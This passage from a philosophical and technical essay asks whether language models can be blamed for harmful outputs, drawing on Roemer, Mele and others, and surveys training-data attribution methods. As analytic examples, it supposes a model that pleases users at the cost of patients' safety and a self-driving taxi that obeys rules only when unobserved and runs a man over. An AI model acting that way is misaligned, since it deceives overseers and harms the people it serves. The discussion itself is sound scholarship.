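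Roemer (2002), in *Equality of opportunity*, gives a simpler numerical example. Effort in an advantaged group ranges evenly from 1 to 2, and in a disadvantaged group from 0.25 to 1.25. A person's rank is the share of their own group that made less effort. Because each range is 1 wide, that share equals the person's effort minus the group's lowest. An effort of 1.2 therefore puts someone at the 95th centile of the disadvantaged group but the 20th centile of the advantaged one. On Roemer's view, the disadvantaged person tried very hard and the advantaged person didn't. This is a relative assessment whose baseline is how other people in the same circumstances behave.

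### Choosing the group, and what is left over

The rank depends on how we group people. If the two groups are equally large and we merge them, an effort of 1.2 falls between the 57th and 58th centiles and looks unremarkable. Roemer lets each society choose its own list of circumstances, and expects the United States to choose a shorter one than Sweden. He describes a child from a poor home without books who grows up caring little about education and identifies with that attitude. Ronald Dworkin, as Roemer reads him, would hold the child responsible for preferences the child accepts as his own, much as the philosophers Wolf opposes would hold JoJo responsible. Roemer would attribute the preferences to circumstances.

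A list can also leave out something important, as Roemer noticed when his list for smokers omitted how prone they were to nicotine addiction. Suppose half the steelworkers are prone to it and have smoked for 30 to 50 years, spread evenly over that range, while the rest have smoked for 10 to 30. A man in the addiction-prone half who has smoked for 32 years has smoked longer than 55% of all the steelworkers, but longer than only 10% of those in his half. Without knowing that he is prone to addiction, we would judge him a little weak-willed rather than unusually restrained.

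Adding circumstances makes the groups smaller. Roemer (2023), in *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity*, calculates that five circumstances (sex, race, rural or urban background, and four levels each of IQ and parental income) divide a population into 128 groups, or types. In a population of about a million, each type has roughly 8,000 people. With enough circumstances, each person would be the only member of their type and couldn't be ranked against anyone.

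Roemer's method counts whatever circumstances don't explain as effort, even when the list of circumstances is perfect. He admits in a footnote to the 2002 paper that it does not separate effort from luck. A steelworker who quit smoking at forty may have been determined, or he may have happened to see a persuasive doctor. David Jenkins, in *Effort as Responsibility*, argues that chance affects people's lives too deeply for us to treat the unexplained part as their own doing. He also objects to comparisons between types. A pupil in a poor district with few jobs and a pupil at an expensive private school may rank equally low within their types, even though the first gave up because the future looked hopeless and the second is coasting.

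Roemer replies that social policy only has to be approximately right. This is a good answer for designing a tax system, but a poor one for blaming a particular person, whom the approximation may misjudge. Ranking well on Roemer's scale also doesn't make someone's conduct good. A Mafia killer would rank well if he murdered fewer people than nine in ten of his relatives do.

### Ranking training runs

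Roemer's method looks easier to apply to models than to people, because engineers can create the comparison group. An engineer could train the same network a hundred times on the same data, changing only the seed, a starting number that determines the random numbers used in training. The resulting hundred models would have identical circumstances. For the largest models, the cost would keep the group much smaller.

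Suppose Model A's training is run a hundred times, and the resulting models give the harmful epilepsy answer at rates spread evenly between 1% and 3%. Suppose the same is true of Model B. Both released models give that answer 2% of the time, so each is average among the runs of its own training, even though the two looked very different when compared with their data.

At least some of the differences between people that circumstances don't explain may be due to effort. It is hard to see what could count as effort in this ranking of models, because the engineer changed only the random seed between training runs. A model that gives the harmful answer only 1% of the time does so because of a lucky seed.

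Roemer accepts that human effort has causes too, but thinks people can be responsible anyway. He once opposed a colleague's suggestion to treat brain scans as circumstances, because every action has a brain state behind it, whether or not the person is responsible. By the same reasoning, tracing an answer to a model's parameters doesn't by itself show that the model has an excuse. But Roemer holds people responsible for actions they seem to have reached by calm, conscious thought, and none of the model's thinking went into choosing the seed.

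Roemer's view of children is a closer match. He thinks people are not responsible for what they do before some age in adolescence, perhaps sixteen, so everything in their lives up to then counts as circumstance. If we treat training as a model's childhood, everything in it is circumstance, including the answers the model produced during reinforcement learning. A released model may still work longer on one question than another. Whether that could count as effort depends on whether the model can recognise and act on reasons, and comparing training runs can't show this.

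The comparison would be more useful for judging the developer. If the models from every run give the harmful answer about equally often, changing the seed won't help, and the developer needs to change the data, the objective or the feedback. If the rates vary widely, a developer that can afford several runs can test the models and release the safest.

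## Whether a designed and trained system can deserve blame or praise

Philosophers who deny that machines can be responsible often name an ability that machines lack, such as the ability to suffer. Engineers can reply that they will add it to a later version. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), Hakli and Mäkelä avoid this reply by imagining a robot that has every ability a moral agent could need. It is conscious, has emotions, knows what its actions will lead to and reflects critically on its values. They argue that it still wouldn't be responsible for what it does, because engineers gave it its character.

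If they are right, training excuses even the most capable model. Other philosophers argue more simply that existing models lack the abilities needed to deserve blame, so there is nothing for their training to excuse.

### The argument from engineered values

Hakli and Mäkelä's argument goes roughly like this:

1. An agent is responsible only if it is autonomous, meaning that it governs itself by values that are its own. Working without a human at the controls, which engineers often call autonomy, is not enough.
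2. A value is not an agent's own if something compelled the agent to have it, unless the agent arranged this itself.
3. Engineers give a robot at least some of its values, and the robot can't get rid of them.
4. Values that an agent acquires in this way are compelled.
5. The robot is therefore not responsible for actions that come from those values.

The second premise comes from the philosopher Alfred Mele. In his best-known story, Ann is a philosophy professor who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but cares more about other things, for reasons she has worked out over many years. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When persuasion fails, he hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers who secretly give Beth the same values and erase the ones that compete with them. Beth now loves long days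 of philosophy and, like Ann, approves of her values when she examines them. Mele thinks Ann is autonomous and Beth is not. Since their minds now work alike in every relevant way, the difference must lie in how they got their values.

Mele calls values, preferences and similar attitudes "pro-attitudes". He calls a pro-attitude practically unsheddable if the agent's own psychology prevents her from voluntarily doing anything that would put her in a position to get rid of it or greatly weaken it. Only an unsheddable pro-attitude can count as compelled. But a smoker who pays a hypnotist to make him hate cigarettes for good has arranged the compulsion himself, so his hatred can still be his own.

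The brainwashers bypassed Beth's control over her mental life. A newly built robot has no such control to bypass, so Mele's story doesn't obviously apply to it. But Mele also imagines a devil who creates an agent with some values it cannot shed, along with reasons for endorsing them. The devil bypasses no existing control, yet Mele still regards some of these values as compelled. He extends this to agents whose values somebody engineers after they come into existence but before they have any control over their minds. Hakli and Mäkelä think robots are in this position.

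The usual objection is that genes and upbringing shape people too. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that whether an outside cause rules out autonomy depends on what kind of cause it is. They describe a soldier's son who absorbs his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years of killing, he begins to have doubts, abandons nearly everything he believed in, and becomes a peace activist. His upbringing gave him bad values but left him able to give them up. Hakli and Mäkelä find it hard to imagine a robot doing the same.

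Hakli and Mäkelä don't think learning changes this. A robot that learns may surprise its makers, but without an objective it would do nothing, not even learn. In reinforcement learning, for example, somebody has to supply a reward function. Hakli and Mäkelä treat this function as a pro-attitude that the robot can't shed and that guides everything it learns afterwards.

But babies also start life with motives they didn't choose and can't shed, such as hunger and an aversion to pain. Hakli and Mäkelä can't dismiss these motives on the grounds that they come from nature rather than an engineer, because they accept Mele's view that compulsion doesn't require an agent who compels. In *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) mention the natural reply that if people can start with inborn desires and become responsible as they acquire new ones, machines that learn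 should be able to as well.

The point about objectives also fits language models poorly. The reward is used only in training, and the released model keeps only the dispositions that the reward produced. These may not resemble the objective at all, as OpenAI's goblins show. To apply the argument to a language model, we have to ask whether the model can shed those dispositions.

### Diana and Ernie

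Mele has another story that is closer to engineering. Gudmunsen's doctoral thesis, *Artificial Moral Agency* (2023), uses it to examine whether designed agents can be responsible. Diana lives in a deterministic universe and knows its state and laws well enough to predict the distant future. She assembles a zygote, atom by atom, inside a woman named Mary, because she has worked out that it will grow into a man who will perform a particular action thirty years later. The man, Ernie, has excellent self-control. When the time comes, he considers his options, judges that action to be best, and does it.

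The zygote argument uses Ernie's case against the view that responsibility is compatible with determinism. Its first premise is that Ernie is not responsible for what he does, because Diana planned it. Its second is that he doesn't differ in any relevant way from an ordinary person in a deterministic universe, whose zygote also had only one possible future. If both premises are true, nobody in such a universe is responsible for anything.

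Harry Frankfurt and Gary Watson reject the first premise. They think Ernie is responsible if he has the right psychology now, such as motives he identifies with, and they say the same about people like Beth. Many philosophers find this hard to believe about Beth. John Martin Fischer therefore excuses Beth but not Ernie. The brainwashers replaced a way of thinking that was Beth's own, while Diana replaced nothing. Derk Pereboom doubts that the timing of the manipulation can matter this much. In one of his cases, neuroscientists program a man called Plum at the start of his life to reason selfishly, and he later commits a murder. Pereboom doesn't see why Plum should be more responsible than if they had programmed him a few seconds before the murder.

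Mele suggests that people who believe in responsibility under determinism should accept that Ernie is responsible. This is awkward for Hakli and Mäkelä, who rely on Mele's theory. Mele can still excuse the devil's creature, because it starts out with values it can't shed. Ernie starts as a cell with no values and presumably grows up able to revise the ones he acquires. On this reading, being unable to shed its values counts against an agent's autonomy, but having a designer does not. Hakli and Mäkelä present their argument as a conceptual point about all robots in a 2019 paper that Altehenger and colleagues quote, but Mele's theory doesn't support a conclusion that broad.

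Gudmunsen's thesis instead rejects the second premise of the zygote argument, using an account by Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias. On this account, the causal source of an action is the cause most strongly and dependably connected to it. When you travel home, the source is usually your decision, because in a wide range of circumstances you would have gone if you decided to and stayed if you didn't. In Ernie's case, the source is what Diana did. Gudmunsen proposes that an agent does not act autonomously if the causal source of the action is something another agent did, whether or not the other agent intended the result. Parents' decision to have a child usually doesn't undermine the child's autonomy in this way, because it doesn't settle what the child will do, but a cult's indoctrination of children from birth may.

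The proposal implies, strangely, that Beth would still be autonomous if she had acquired Ann's values by passing through a freak electrical field, because no other agent would then be the source of what she does. Gudmunsen accepts this. But Beth would have lost her old values just as completely as if the dean had paid for the change, and it is hard to see why she should be to blame for acting on the new ones.

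| What matters | Beth | Ernie | What a responsible machine would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's present psychology (Frankfurt, Watson) | Responsible | Responsible | The right abilities and motives it identifies with |
| Also whether someone replaced its earlier way of thinking (Fischer) | Not responsible | Responsible | The same, and a designer who does not override a way of thinking it already has |
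| Also whether another agent is the causal source of its actions (Gudmunsen's thesis) | Not responsible | Not responsible | The same abilities and motives, and a designer who is not the causal source of what it does |

The last requirement is by far the hardest to meet. The thesis argues that every system produced by ordinary machine learning fails it, and that to meet it a designer would probably have to let machines evolve in something like the way animals did. Gudmunsen's later article, *Designing responsible agents* (2025), replies directly to Hakli and Mäkelä and concludes that designed agents can be responsible on every mainstream theory of responsibility, although how hard they are to build depends on which reply we accept to cases like Ernie's. This undermines the claim that being designed always excuses an agent, but it doesn't show that anyone has built a responsible machine.

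### Upbringing or brainwashing

If a language model has values, such as a preference for reassuring people, the stage of training at which it got them determines whether the process was something like upbringing or something like brainwashing.

The parameters are random before pretraining, so the developer has no earlier values to override, and the comparison with Beth fails. The training text also differs from a brainwashing programme because it contains attacks on and defences of almost every value people have held, mostly by writers who had no plans for the model. In this respect pretraining resembles growing up among many people who disagree. But a child can argue back and gradually gains some say over whom to listen to, while the network has no control over the text it is trained on. Any values it acquires form before it could have had any control over them. This is close to Mele's case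 of engineering an agent before it has control over its mind, although developers choose much of the text for reasons that have little to do with values.

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning come closer to what the dean did. The developer is now changing a system that already has considerable abilities, often to give it a particular character, and doesn't need the system's agreement. But the brainwashers erased values that Beth had spent years refining. A base model will continue a swindler's letter as readily as a sermon, so it is hard to identify values of its own that the developer erased. The cases would be more alike if a developer took a finished assistant that was consistently careful about medicine and retrained it to tell patients whatever cheered them up.

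Mele's remaining conditions concern whether the model can shed its values and whether it arranged to have them. It didn't arrange to have them, since it chose none of its training inputs. Whether it can shed them is less clear. A user may persuade a model to set aside a habit for the length of a conversation, which looks a little like shedding. But talking to a model doesn't ordinarily change its parameters, so the next conversation starts with the same habit, whereas the soldier's son only had to change his mind once. A model with access to its own training software might be able to change its values more lastingly by writing new examples and fine-tuning itself on them. If nothing in its existing dispositions prevented it from doing this voluntarily, its original values would be sheddable by Mele's definition, and Hakli and Mäkelä's third premise would be false of it.

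By Mele's standards, an ordinary language model is most like the agent that the devil created, and any values it has are probably compelled.

Gudmunsen's test is harder to apply because so many people contribute to a model. Models A and B give the same harmful epilepsy advice, although it was common only in Model A's data. No single forum post affects Model A's answers much, so no writer is a good candidate for their causal source, though the developer that chose to include the forum may be. If Model B gives the advice because its developer rewarded cheerful replies, the developer's choice is an obvious candidate. Gudmunsen would excuse Model B on those grounds, even though the developer never wanted the harmful answer.

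### Whether language models have the abilities

The discussion so far assumes that the machine has the abilities a responsible agent needs. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that language models have them. Keshet thinks responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to things. Such an agent needs thoughts that mean something to the agent itself (intrinsic intentionality) and must be able to regard its actions as its own. A thermometer that reads 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned but hasn't made a mistake. Keshet thinks the same is true of language models, because they only map inputs to probabilities, and picking a token at random isn't a choice.

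Keshet is right that an unlucky random draw doesn't make a model the author of a harmful answer, but the rest of the argument is weaker. Describing a system as a mapping from inputs to probabilities doesn't rule out other true descriptions of it. Roemer noted that brain scans, similarly, don't show that people aren't responsible. Keshet also describes training as predicting human text and writes that sampling plays no part in it. That leaves out reinforcement learning, which scores answers the model itself has sampled. Training therefore involves more than the statistics of what people have written, though this doesn't prove that the answers mean anything to the model.

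Keshet illustrates a missing commitment with a model that asserts in one conversation that people ought to keep promises, justifies breaking them in another, and cannot reconcile the two. When shown both answers, a current model can usually write a plausible reconciliation. Keshet would call this a simulation of moral reasoning. But if every such answer counts as simulation, the conclusion depends on the theory of meaning rather than on anything models fail to do, and philosophers have disagreed about that theory since John Searle proposed a version of it in 1980.

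The evidence on the other side isn't strong either. Porter (2024), in *Moral Agency in Silico*, gave language models moral dilemmas, then introduced personal relationships or social pressure and asked the models to reconsider. Porter takes the revised judgements as a sign that the models respond to reasons and so have a kind of free will. But people in the training text change their minds when a story changes, so a model could learn the pattern without weighing reasons. And changing a moral judgement under social pressure is often a failure to respond to reasons. A better test would use unfamiliar cases and check whether the model changes its answer when given good reasons and keeps it when given bad ones.

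Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, is also sceptical about existing systems but leaves more room for future ones. Semler argues that a moral agent doesn't need to be conscious. Semler also distinguishes agents whose actions can be morally wrong from agents who are responsible for them, so a machine might someday do wrong without being to blame. Semler concludes that the systems examined are neither kind of agent. They lack mental states, so they can't act intentionally, and they have little moral understanding and only a minimal ability to respond to moral reasons. Models have improved a great deal since the thesis appeared in January 2025. This could overturn Semler's verdict on their moral competence, because that verdict depends on what systems can do. Greater capability wouldn't affect Keshet's argument in the same way, as long as models still work by sampling tokens.

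### Calling a machine ruthless

Altehenger and colleagues think some AI systems can already be blameworthy, but in an undemanding sense. Their example is Tesber, a self-driving taxi whose goal is to maximise profit. It has learned that obeying traffic rules usually increases profit, except when nobody is watching. One night it finds a man lying in a narrow lane while its passengers are deep in conversation. It can't drive around him, and stopping would take time, so it runs him over. Travis, a human driver with the same goal, does the same for the same reason. We would call Travis ruthless and disapprove of what he did, and Altehenger and colleagues argue we can say the same of Tesber.

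The argument relies on a theory by Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, on which people are to blame for an action if it comes from wanting something bad for its own sake, or from not caring about something good, such as other people staying alive. The theory also applies to praise. A healthcare robot that helps a patient because it wants to relieve suffering for its own sake shows good will.

A machine can only meet these conditions if it has desires. Altehenger and colleagues consider four theories of desire and argue that Tesber has desires on three of them. On the fourth, desires are dispositions to have certain feelings, and they leave open whether a machine could have those. On Arpaly and Schroeder's own theory, to want something is to have a learning system that treats it as a reward. For example, when Louis dances with Ella and she smiles at a good step, his learning system treats the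 smile as a reward, which makes him more likely to repeat the step. Tesber has desires on this theory if it is still learning from its profits. A released language model whose parameters no longer change might not, because the developer kept the system that rewarded it. It could still have desires on the simpler view that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that bring it about.

Tesber's lack of concern for human life must also explain what it did. An absence can explain an outcome only if the missing thing was a realistic possibility. Crops can fail because the rain didn't come, but not because aliens didn't bring eternal life to every creature on Earth. Altehenger and colleagues therefore require that the machine could easily have had the missing desire, and Tesber's designers could have built it in. They think toddlers and dogs couldn't easily have had the desire, so their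 theory doesn't blame toddlers or dogs. It seems odd, though, that a machine is more open to blame the more easily its designers could have improved it. That sounds more like a reason to blame the designers, which Altehenger and colleagues say their view allows.

Their answer to Hakli and Mäkelä is persuasive but limited. A manipulated agent may not deserve harsh treatment, but Travis would still be ruthless if evil neuroscientists had made him so. The judgement describes what he is like, and his history doesn't make it false. This kind of blame involves no resentment and doesn't justify punishment, so it is weaker than what people usually mean by deserving blame. Altehenger and Menges (2024) argue that blaming AI systems can serve many of the same purposes as blaming people, such as expressing a protest or showing which norms we are committed to. Blame can serve these purposes whether or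 not its target deserves it.

Training history may still help us decide whether a word like "ruthless" fits. Suppose Model A gives its harmful answer because it learned from its data that stopping epilepsy medication is safe, while Model B learned that stopping is dangerous but favours replies that please people. If we can attribute beliefs and desires to them, Model A is mistaken, like the woman who honestly believes the cyanide is sugar, and Model B cares too little about the patient. The history is evidence of what each model is like, not an excuse, and using it this way doesn't depend on whether either model did better than its data.

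### When there is nothing to excuse

If Keshet or Semler is right about current models, neither Model A nor Model B deserves blame for its advice, and we can say so without knowing anything about their training. Semler imagines that Tommy has destroyed Marvin's house. If Tommy is a strong gust of wind, nobody investigates the weather that produced it before deciding not to blame it. The wind needs no excuse because it could never have been to blame. On Wolf's account, even JoJo, the dictator's son, is excused because he lacks the relevant ability, not because of the upbringing that removed it.

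If neither model has the abilities that responsibility requires, a relative assessment can't make Model B more to blame than Model A, or make Model A deserve praise. Training could excuse a machine only if it had those abilities, and only if Hakli and Mäkelä, or others who think history matters in itself, are right about responsibility. Even then, it would excuse only the machine and not the people who trained it, just as we may not blame Beth if she starts neglecting her friends after the brainwashing, but can still blame the dean.

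## Tracing an output to the training examples that produced it

We can blame the dean for how Beth treats her friends only if the brainwashing changed how she treats them. Similarly, anyone who blames a developer for its choice of training data has to show that the data made a difference. Finding similar text in the data isn't enough. Suppose Model A tells people with epilepsy that they can stop their medication, and its data include many posts from a patients' forum that say the same. The model might still have given that advice if any one of those posts had been left out.

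Data attribution means estimating how much particular training examples contributed to a model's output. The standard definition of an example's contribution is counterfactual. It is how much the output would have differed if the developer had trained the model without that example. The output has to be a number, such as the probability the model assigns to a certain answer. Attribution can therefore help explain why Model A gives the harmful answer in 2% of conversations, but not why one patient received that answer when another patient with the same question didn't, because that difference came from random sampling.

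### Removing one example at a time

The most direct method is leave-one-out retraining, which means training the model again without a given example and comparing the results. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) treats the effect of removal as the gold standard but considers it infeasible to compute exactly, because every example needs its own training run. That would mean 9.7 billion runs for the web documents the Olmo team kept after removing duplicates.

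Two training runs on identical data can produce noticeably different models if their random seeds differ, and the data can't explain that difference. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) point out in *MAGIC* that most methods therefore predict how a new model trained without the example would behave on average. They instead fix the seed and the order of the data to ask how one particular model would have differed. A patient who followed Model A's advice has reason to care about that particular model, while a developer choosing data for its next model will care more about the average.

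A model with one parameter, θ, illustrates the calculation. Its training data are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10. Training picks the θ with the lowest average loss, where the loss on a number *x* is ½(*x* − θ)². The best θ is the mean, 4. Removing the 10 lowers the mean to 2, so its leave-one-out effect is −2.

### Estimating the effect without retraining

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought an older idea from statistics into deep learning. Instead of removing an example, they work out how the trained parameters would respond to a tiny change in its weight, and then extrapolate. The derivation goes like this:

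1. Training finds the parameters with the lowest average loss. At that point the average loss has no slope in any direction.
2. Now give one example a little extra weight, ε. The loss on that example alone usually does have a slope, *g*, called the example gradient. The total slope is now ε*g*, so the parameters are no longer at the lowest point.
3. The parameters must move until the slope is zero again. How far they move depends on the curvature of the average loss, which mathematicians record in a table of second derivatives called the Hessian, *H*. A move of Δ changes the slope by about *H*Δ, so *H*Δ + ε*g* = 0 and Δ = −ε*H*⁻¹*g*.
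4. Each of the *n* examples has a weight of 1/*n* in the average. Removing one means setting ε to −1/*n*, which moves the parameters by about *H*⁻¹*g*/*n*.
5. The query gradient, *q*, is the rate at which the output we care about changes as the parameters change. Multiplying by it gives the predicted change in the output, *q* · *H*⁻¹*g*/*n*.

In the model of four numbers, the slope of the loss on 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. The curvature is 1. The query gradient is also 1, because the output we care about is θ itself. The influence function therefore predicts that removing the 10 will shift the mean by −6/4 = −1.5, but the true shift is −2.

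The estimate is too small because it ignores that removing the 10 also reduces the curvature. The three remaining numbers have a combined weight of ¾, so the curvature falls to ¾, and dividing −1.5 by ¾ gives the true effect, −2. For a mean of *n* numbers, the estimate is always (*n* − 1)/*n* of the true effect, so with a million numbers the error would be negligible.

The error grows again when we remove many examples at once. If we remove both 3 and 10, the formula predicts a shift of −1.25, but the mean falls by 2.5. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) describes this weakness and adds a correction that makes the estimates for linear models more accurate. The weakness matters for Model A because we would naturally ask about the effect of the whole forum rather than a single post.

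The inverse Hessian in the formula accounts for the other training examples. Removing one example hardly moves the parameters if the rest of the data constrain them tightly, but it can move them a long way if that example was the only one pulling them in some direction. Koh and Liang checked their estimates on a simple classifier of handwritten digits. For one digit that the classifier got wrong, they found the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence and retrained without each image in turn. The predicted changes closely matched the actual ones.

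That classifier had a single best setting of its parameters, and training reached it. A large neural network has many settings that fit the data about equally well, and developers usually stop training before it reaches any of them. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that, under these conditions, influence functions are a poor match for the results of actual retraining. Influence functions come closer to approximating the effect of adjusting the finished model slightly towards or away from an example, while penalising changes to its parameters and its other outputs. We can learn something about the finished model this way, but a model that had never trained on the example might have developed quite differently.

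### What the main methods compute

The largest model that Grosse and colleagues studied has 52 billion parameters, so its Hessian would have 52 billion rows and 52 billion columns. They instead use an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer of the network separately. It builds each layer's curvature from two much smaller tables, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs, and then corrects the amount of curvature in each direction. They only have to do this once and can reuse the result for every query.

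With this method, they found that influence was usually spread over many training sequences. In the largest model, the most influential sequences often shared a theme with the output but few of its words. But they searched only a fraction of the pretraining text and did not cover fine-tuning.

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) treats the network's output as a linear function of its parameters near their final values. This turns the problem into logistic regression, a standard statistical model that already has a formula for the effect of leaving out an example. The inputs to this regression are gradients with as many entries as the network has parameters, so *TRAK* compresses them with random projections that roughly preserve how similar they are. It then averages the resulting scores over several networks, each trained on a random part of the data, and sets small scores to zero.

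TRAK's developers tested it by drawing 100 random halves of the training data, training five models on each, and checking whether TRAK's scores predicted which halves would produce higher outputs. TRAK did about as well as datamodels, a method that fits its scores to the results of thousands of training runs, while using less than a hundredth of the computation on average.

Other methods use information from during training as well as from the finished model. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes several of them. TracIn compares a training example's gradient with the query's gradient at several saved points in training and adds up the results. If the two gradients point the same way, an update that lowers the loss on the example also lowers it on the query. SOURCE also approximates how later updates carry an example's effect forward.

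Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, differentiates through every update in the training run, which gives the exact influence function. They removed random sets of 1% of the training data and compared the losses MAGIC predicted with those of models retrained without that data. The rank correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model that they fine-tuned. On the language model, earlier methods did no better than chance.

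According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), achieving this accuracy takes about as much computation as training the model, although the result for one query can then be used to predict the effect of removing any set of examples. The training procedure must also respond smoothly to small changes in the examples' weights. Many standard procedures don't, so developers may have to modify them first. Even an exact derivative only describes the effect of small changes in weight, so MAGIC would also predict that removing 10 from 1, 2, 3 and 10 changes the mean by −1.5, when the actual change is −2.

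Text matching takes much less computation because it doesn't use the model. BM25, a formula from search engines, ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives more weight to rare words. OLMoTrace, a tool for the Olmo models, looks for word-for-word matches between an answer and the training text. Given the same question and answer, these methods return the same documents for any two models with the same training data, even if the documents affected only one of them.

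### Two copies of the same page

Suppose two identical web pages state a fact, and either page is enough to teach it to the model. If we remove one page and retrain, the model still learns the fact from the other. Leave-one-out retraining therefore gives each page a score of zero, although the model would not know the fact if both were removed.

The Shapley value, from game theory, avoids this result. It credits each page with the improvement the page makes when added to the training data, averaged over every order in which the pages could be added one at a time. The page added first gets a credit of 1, and the other gets 0. Each page comes first in half of the orders, so its average credit is ½.

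A third approach is to train many models, each on a random half of the pages. A page's score is the average result of the models trained with it minus the average result of those trained without it. Datamodels work roughly this way, and Park and colleagues use random subsets in TRAK partly to cope with duplicates. The table gives each page's score under all three approaches, including for a case in which the two pages contain different information and the model needs both.

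| | Only one page | Two identical pages | Fifty identical pages | Two pages, both needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Random halves | 1 | ½ | Almost 0 | ½ |
| Shapley value | 1 | ½ | 1/50 | ½ |

Shapley values add up to the total effect, which makes them attractive for dividing a payment among the owners of the pages. But a page can get ½ whether it was dispensable or indispensable, and someone deciding whether to delete it needs to know which. Owners can also manipulate the shares. The owner of one of the two identical pages could raise his share from a half to two thirds by publishing another copy. Exact calculation is impractical for real training data, since even 20 documents have more than a million subsets and each would need its own training run.

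Model A's forum is like the case with fifty pages. If thousands of posts recommend stopping medication, each may have a leave-one-out score close to zero, so adding up the scores could wrongly suggest that the forum made no difference. Most attribution methods nevertheless score groups of examples this way, as Park and colleagues point out. It is safer to estimate the effect of removing the whole forum, and ideally to confirm it by retraining.

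### Testing the methods on invented facts

When a model is trained on ordinary web text, nobody knows for certain where it learned something. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) solve this problem by inventing facts. In their benchmark, CATT, they fine-tune a language model with 4 billion parameters on documents about made-up functions, each of which always returns the same value. Only documents about a function can have taught the model its value. They then ask the model for the value in a format that those documents never use, and see which documents each attribution method ranks highest. If *N* documents state a fact, recall is the share of them that appear in the top *N*.

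TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 with one document per fact to below 0.1 with 50 differently worded documents per fact, while EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. The other gradient-based methods stayed below 0.35 throughout. Adding irrelevant documents that copied the format of the question reduced TRAK's recall to nearly zero, even with one document per fact. No gradient-based method scored above 0.32 on another task, about invented rules for sorting objects.

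The redundancy problem may explain some of this. When 50 documents state a fact, removing one changes little, so a low score may be accurate even though the benchmark counts it as a miss. But Yu and colleagues trace much of the failure to how the methods calculate their scores. If the model gives a token the probability *p*, the gradient of the usual loss contains the factor 1 − *p*. Once the model predicts the crucial token with a probability of 0.99, that factor scales the token's gradient by 0.01. A document that taught the model a great deal can therefore look unimportant by the end of training, when the model has little left to learn from it. The methods then average over every token in the document, most of which have nothing to do with the fact.

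Yu and colleagues tried a different loss, the negative log-odds, whose gradient doesn't have this factor. They also tried averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In a test with 50 documents per fact and distracting documents, a method that multiplies gradients together had a recall of 0.01. Selecting tokens raised it to 0.30, changing the loss raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. Averaged over all the tests, the two changes together improved the recall of six methods by 35 to 72 percentage points.

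The changed loss is not the one that trained the model, so the new scores may no longer measure the effect of removing a document. Yu and colleagues checked this on an existing dataset of real facts by removing the highest-ranked documents and retraining. With the largest removals, accuracy fell by 8% when standard TRAK chose the documents and by 40% when TRAK used the new loss. For EK-FAC, the drop grew from 30% to 46% with both changes. This is better evidence than the recall scores because it measures the effect of removal directly.

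BM25 did well throughout CATT because the name of an invented function is a rare word that identifies the right documents. It does worse when there is no such clue. In *Influcoder*, Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026) used several methods to find 66 toxic examples in a pool of 10,000. On a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1, BM25 scored 0.29 and a gradient-based method called LESS scored 0.66.

Berdoz and colleagues found a similar contrast between facts and style. They trained small models on Wikipedia or literary texts, had each model generate text, and used BM25 and their own gradient-based method to rank the training passages by their influence on that text. They then trained the model for one more step on the top passages and measured how much the probability of its own output changed. For Wikipedia facts, the top passage from BM25 changed the probability by 159%, and the top passage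 from their method changed it by 134%. For literary style, the top 20 passages changed it by 104% with BM25 and 471% with their method. For four of the literary outputs, they also retrained from scratch without the top passages. Removing the passages their method chose had the largest negative effect, but four outputs from small models are weak evidence.

LESS took about 80 minutes to score the pool of 10,000 for a model with a billion parameters. At that speed, 9.7 billion documents would take nearly 150 years on the same hardware. Liu and colleagues have run gradient-based attribution on a model with 110 billion parameters, but they scored only 512 training sequences in each test. Researchers can save time by choosing candidates with word matching and applying a gradient-based method only to those, as Grosse and colleagues sometimes did. This will miss any document that influenced the output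 without sharing its vocabulary.

### Errors that build up during training

Methods that follow the training run have their own source of error. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested them against the effect of dropping an example from only one update. They measured that effect by repeating the rest of the run unchanged and comparing the results at the end.

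The formula for predicting this difference starts with the change that the example made to the parameters, which is its gradient times the learning rate η (the size of each training step). Every later update multiplies that change by 1 − η*h*, where *h* is the curvature at that point (a matrix in a real network). If η is 0.1 and *h* is always 1, then 20 later updates reduce the change to 12% of its original size. The same post can therefore affect the model more or less depending on when it came up in training. Its author did not control that timing, which makes this an unusually pure case of resultant luck.

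Most such methods assume that the developer updated the parameters with a simple algorithm. Developers almost always use AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and rescales the update to each parameter. When Deng and colleagues changed the formula to match AdamW, the rank correlation between its estimates and the true effects rose from 0.48 to 0.84 for GPT-2 at a low learning rate. For a Llama model with about a billion parameters, at the highest learning rate they tried, it rose only from 0.16 to 0.28. The remaining error grew with the learning rate and with the number of updates after the example. An example from early in a long pretraining run is therefore likely to be especially hard to trace this way.

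### Choosing the method that gives the right answer

If these methods all roughly estimated the same thing, we might expect them to roughly agree. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods from four families. One family uses gradients, one uses the model's internal states, one compares documents using separate text-embedding models, and one counts shared words. The researchers fine-tuned seven models on five datasets and used every method to score 1,000 random documents from each dataset.

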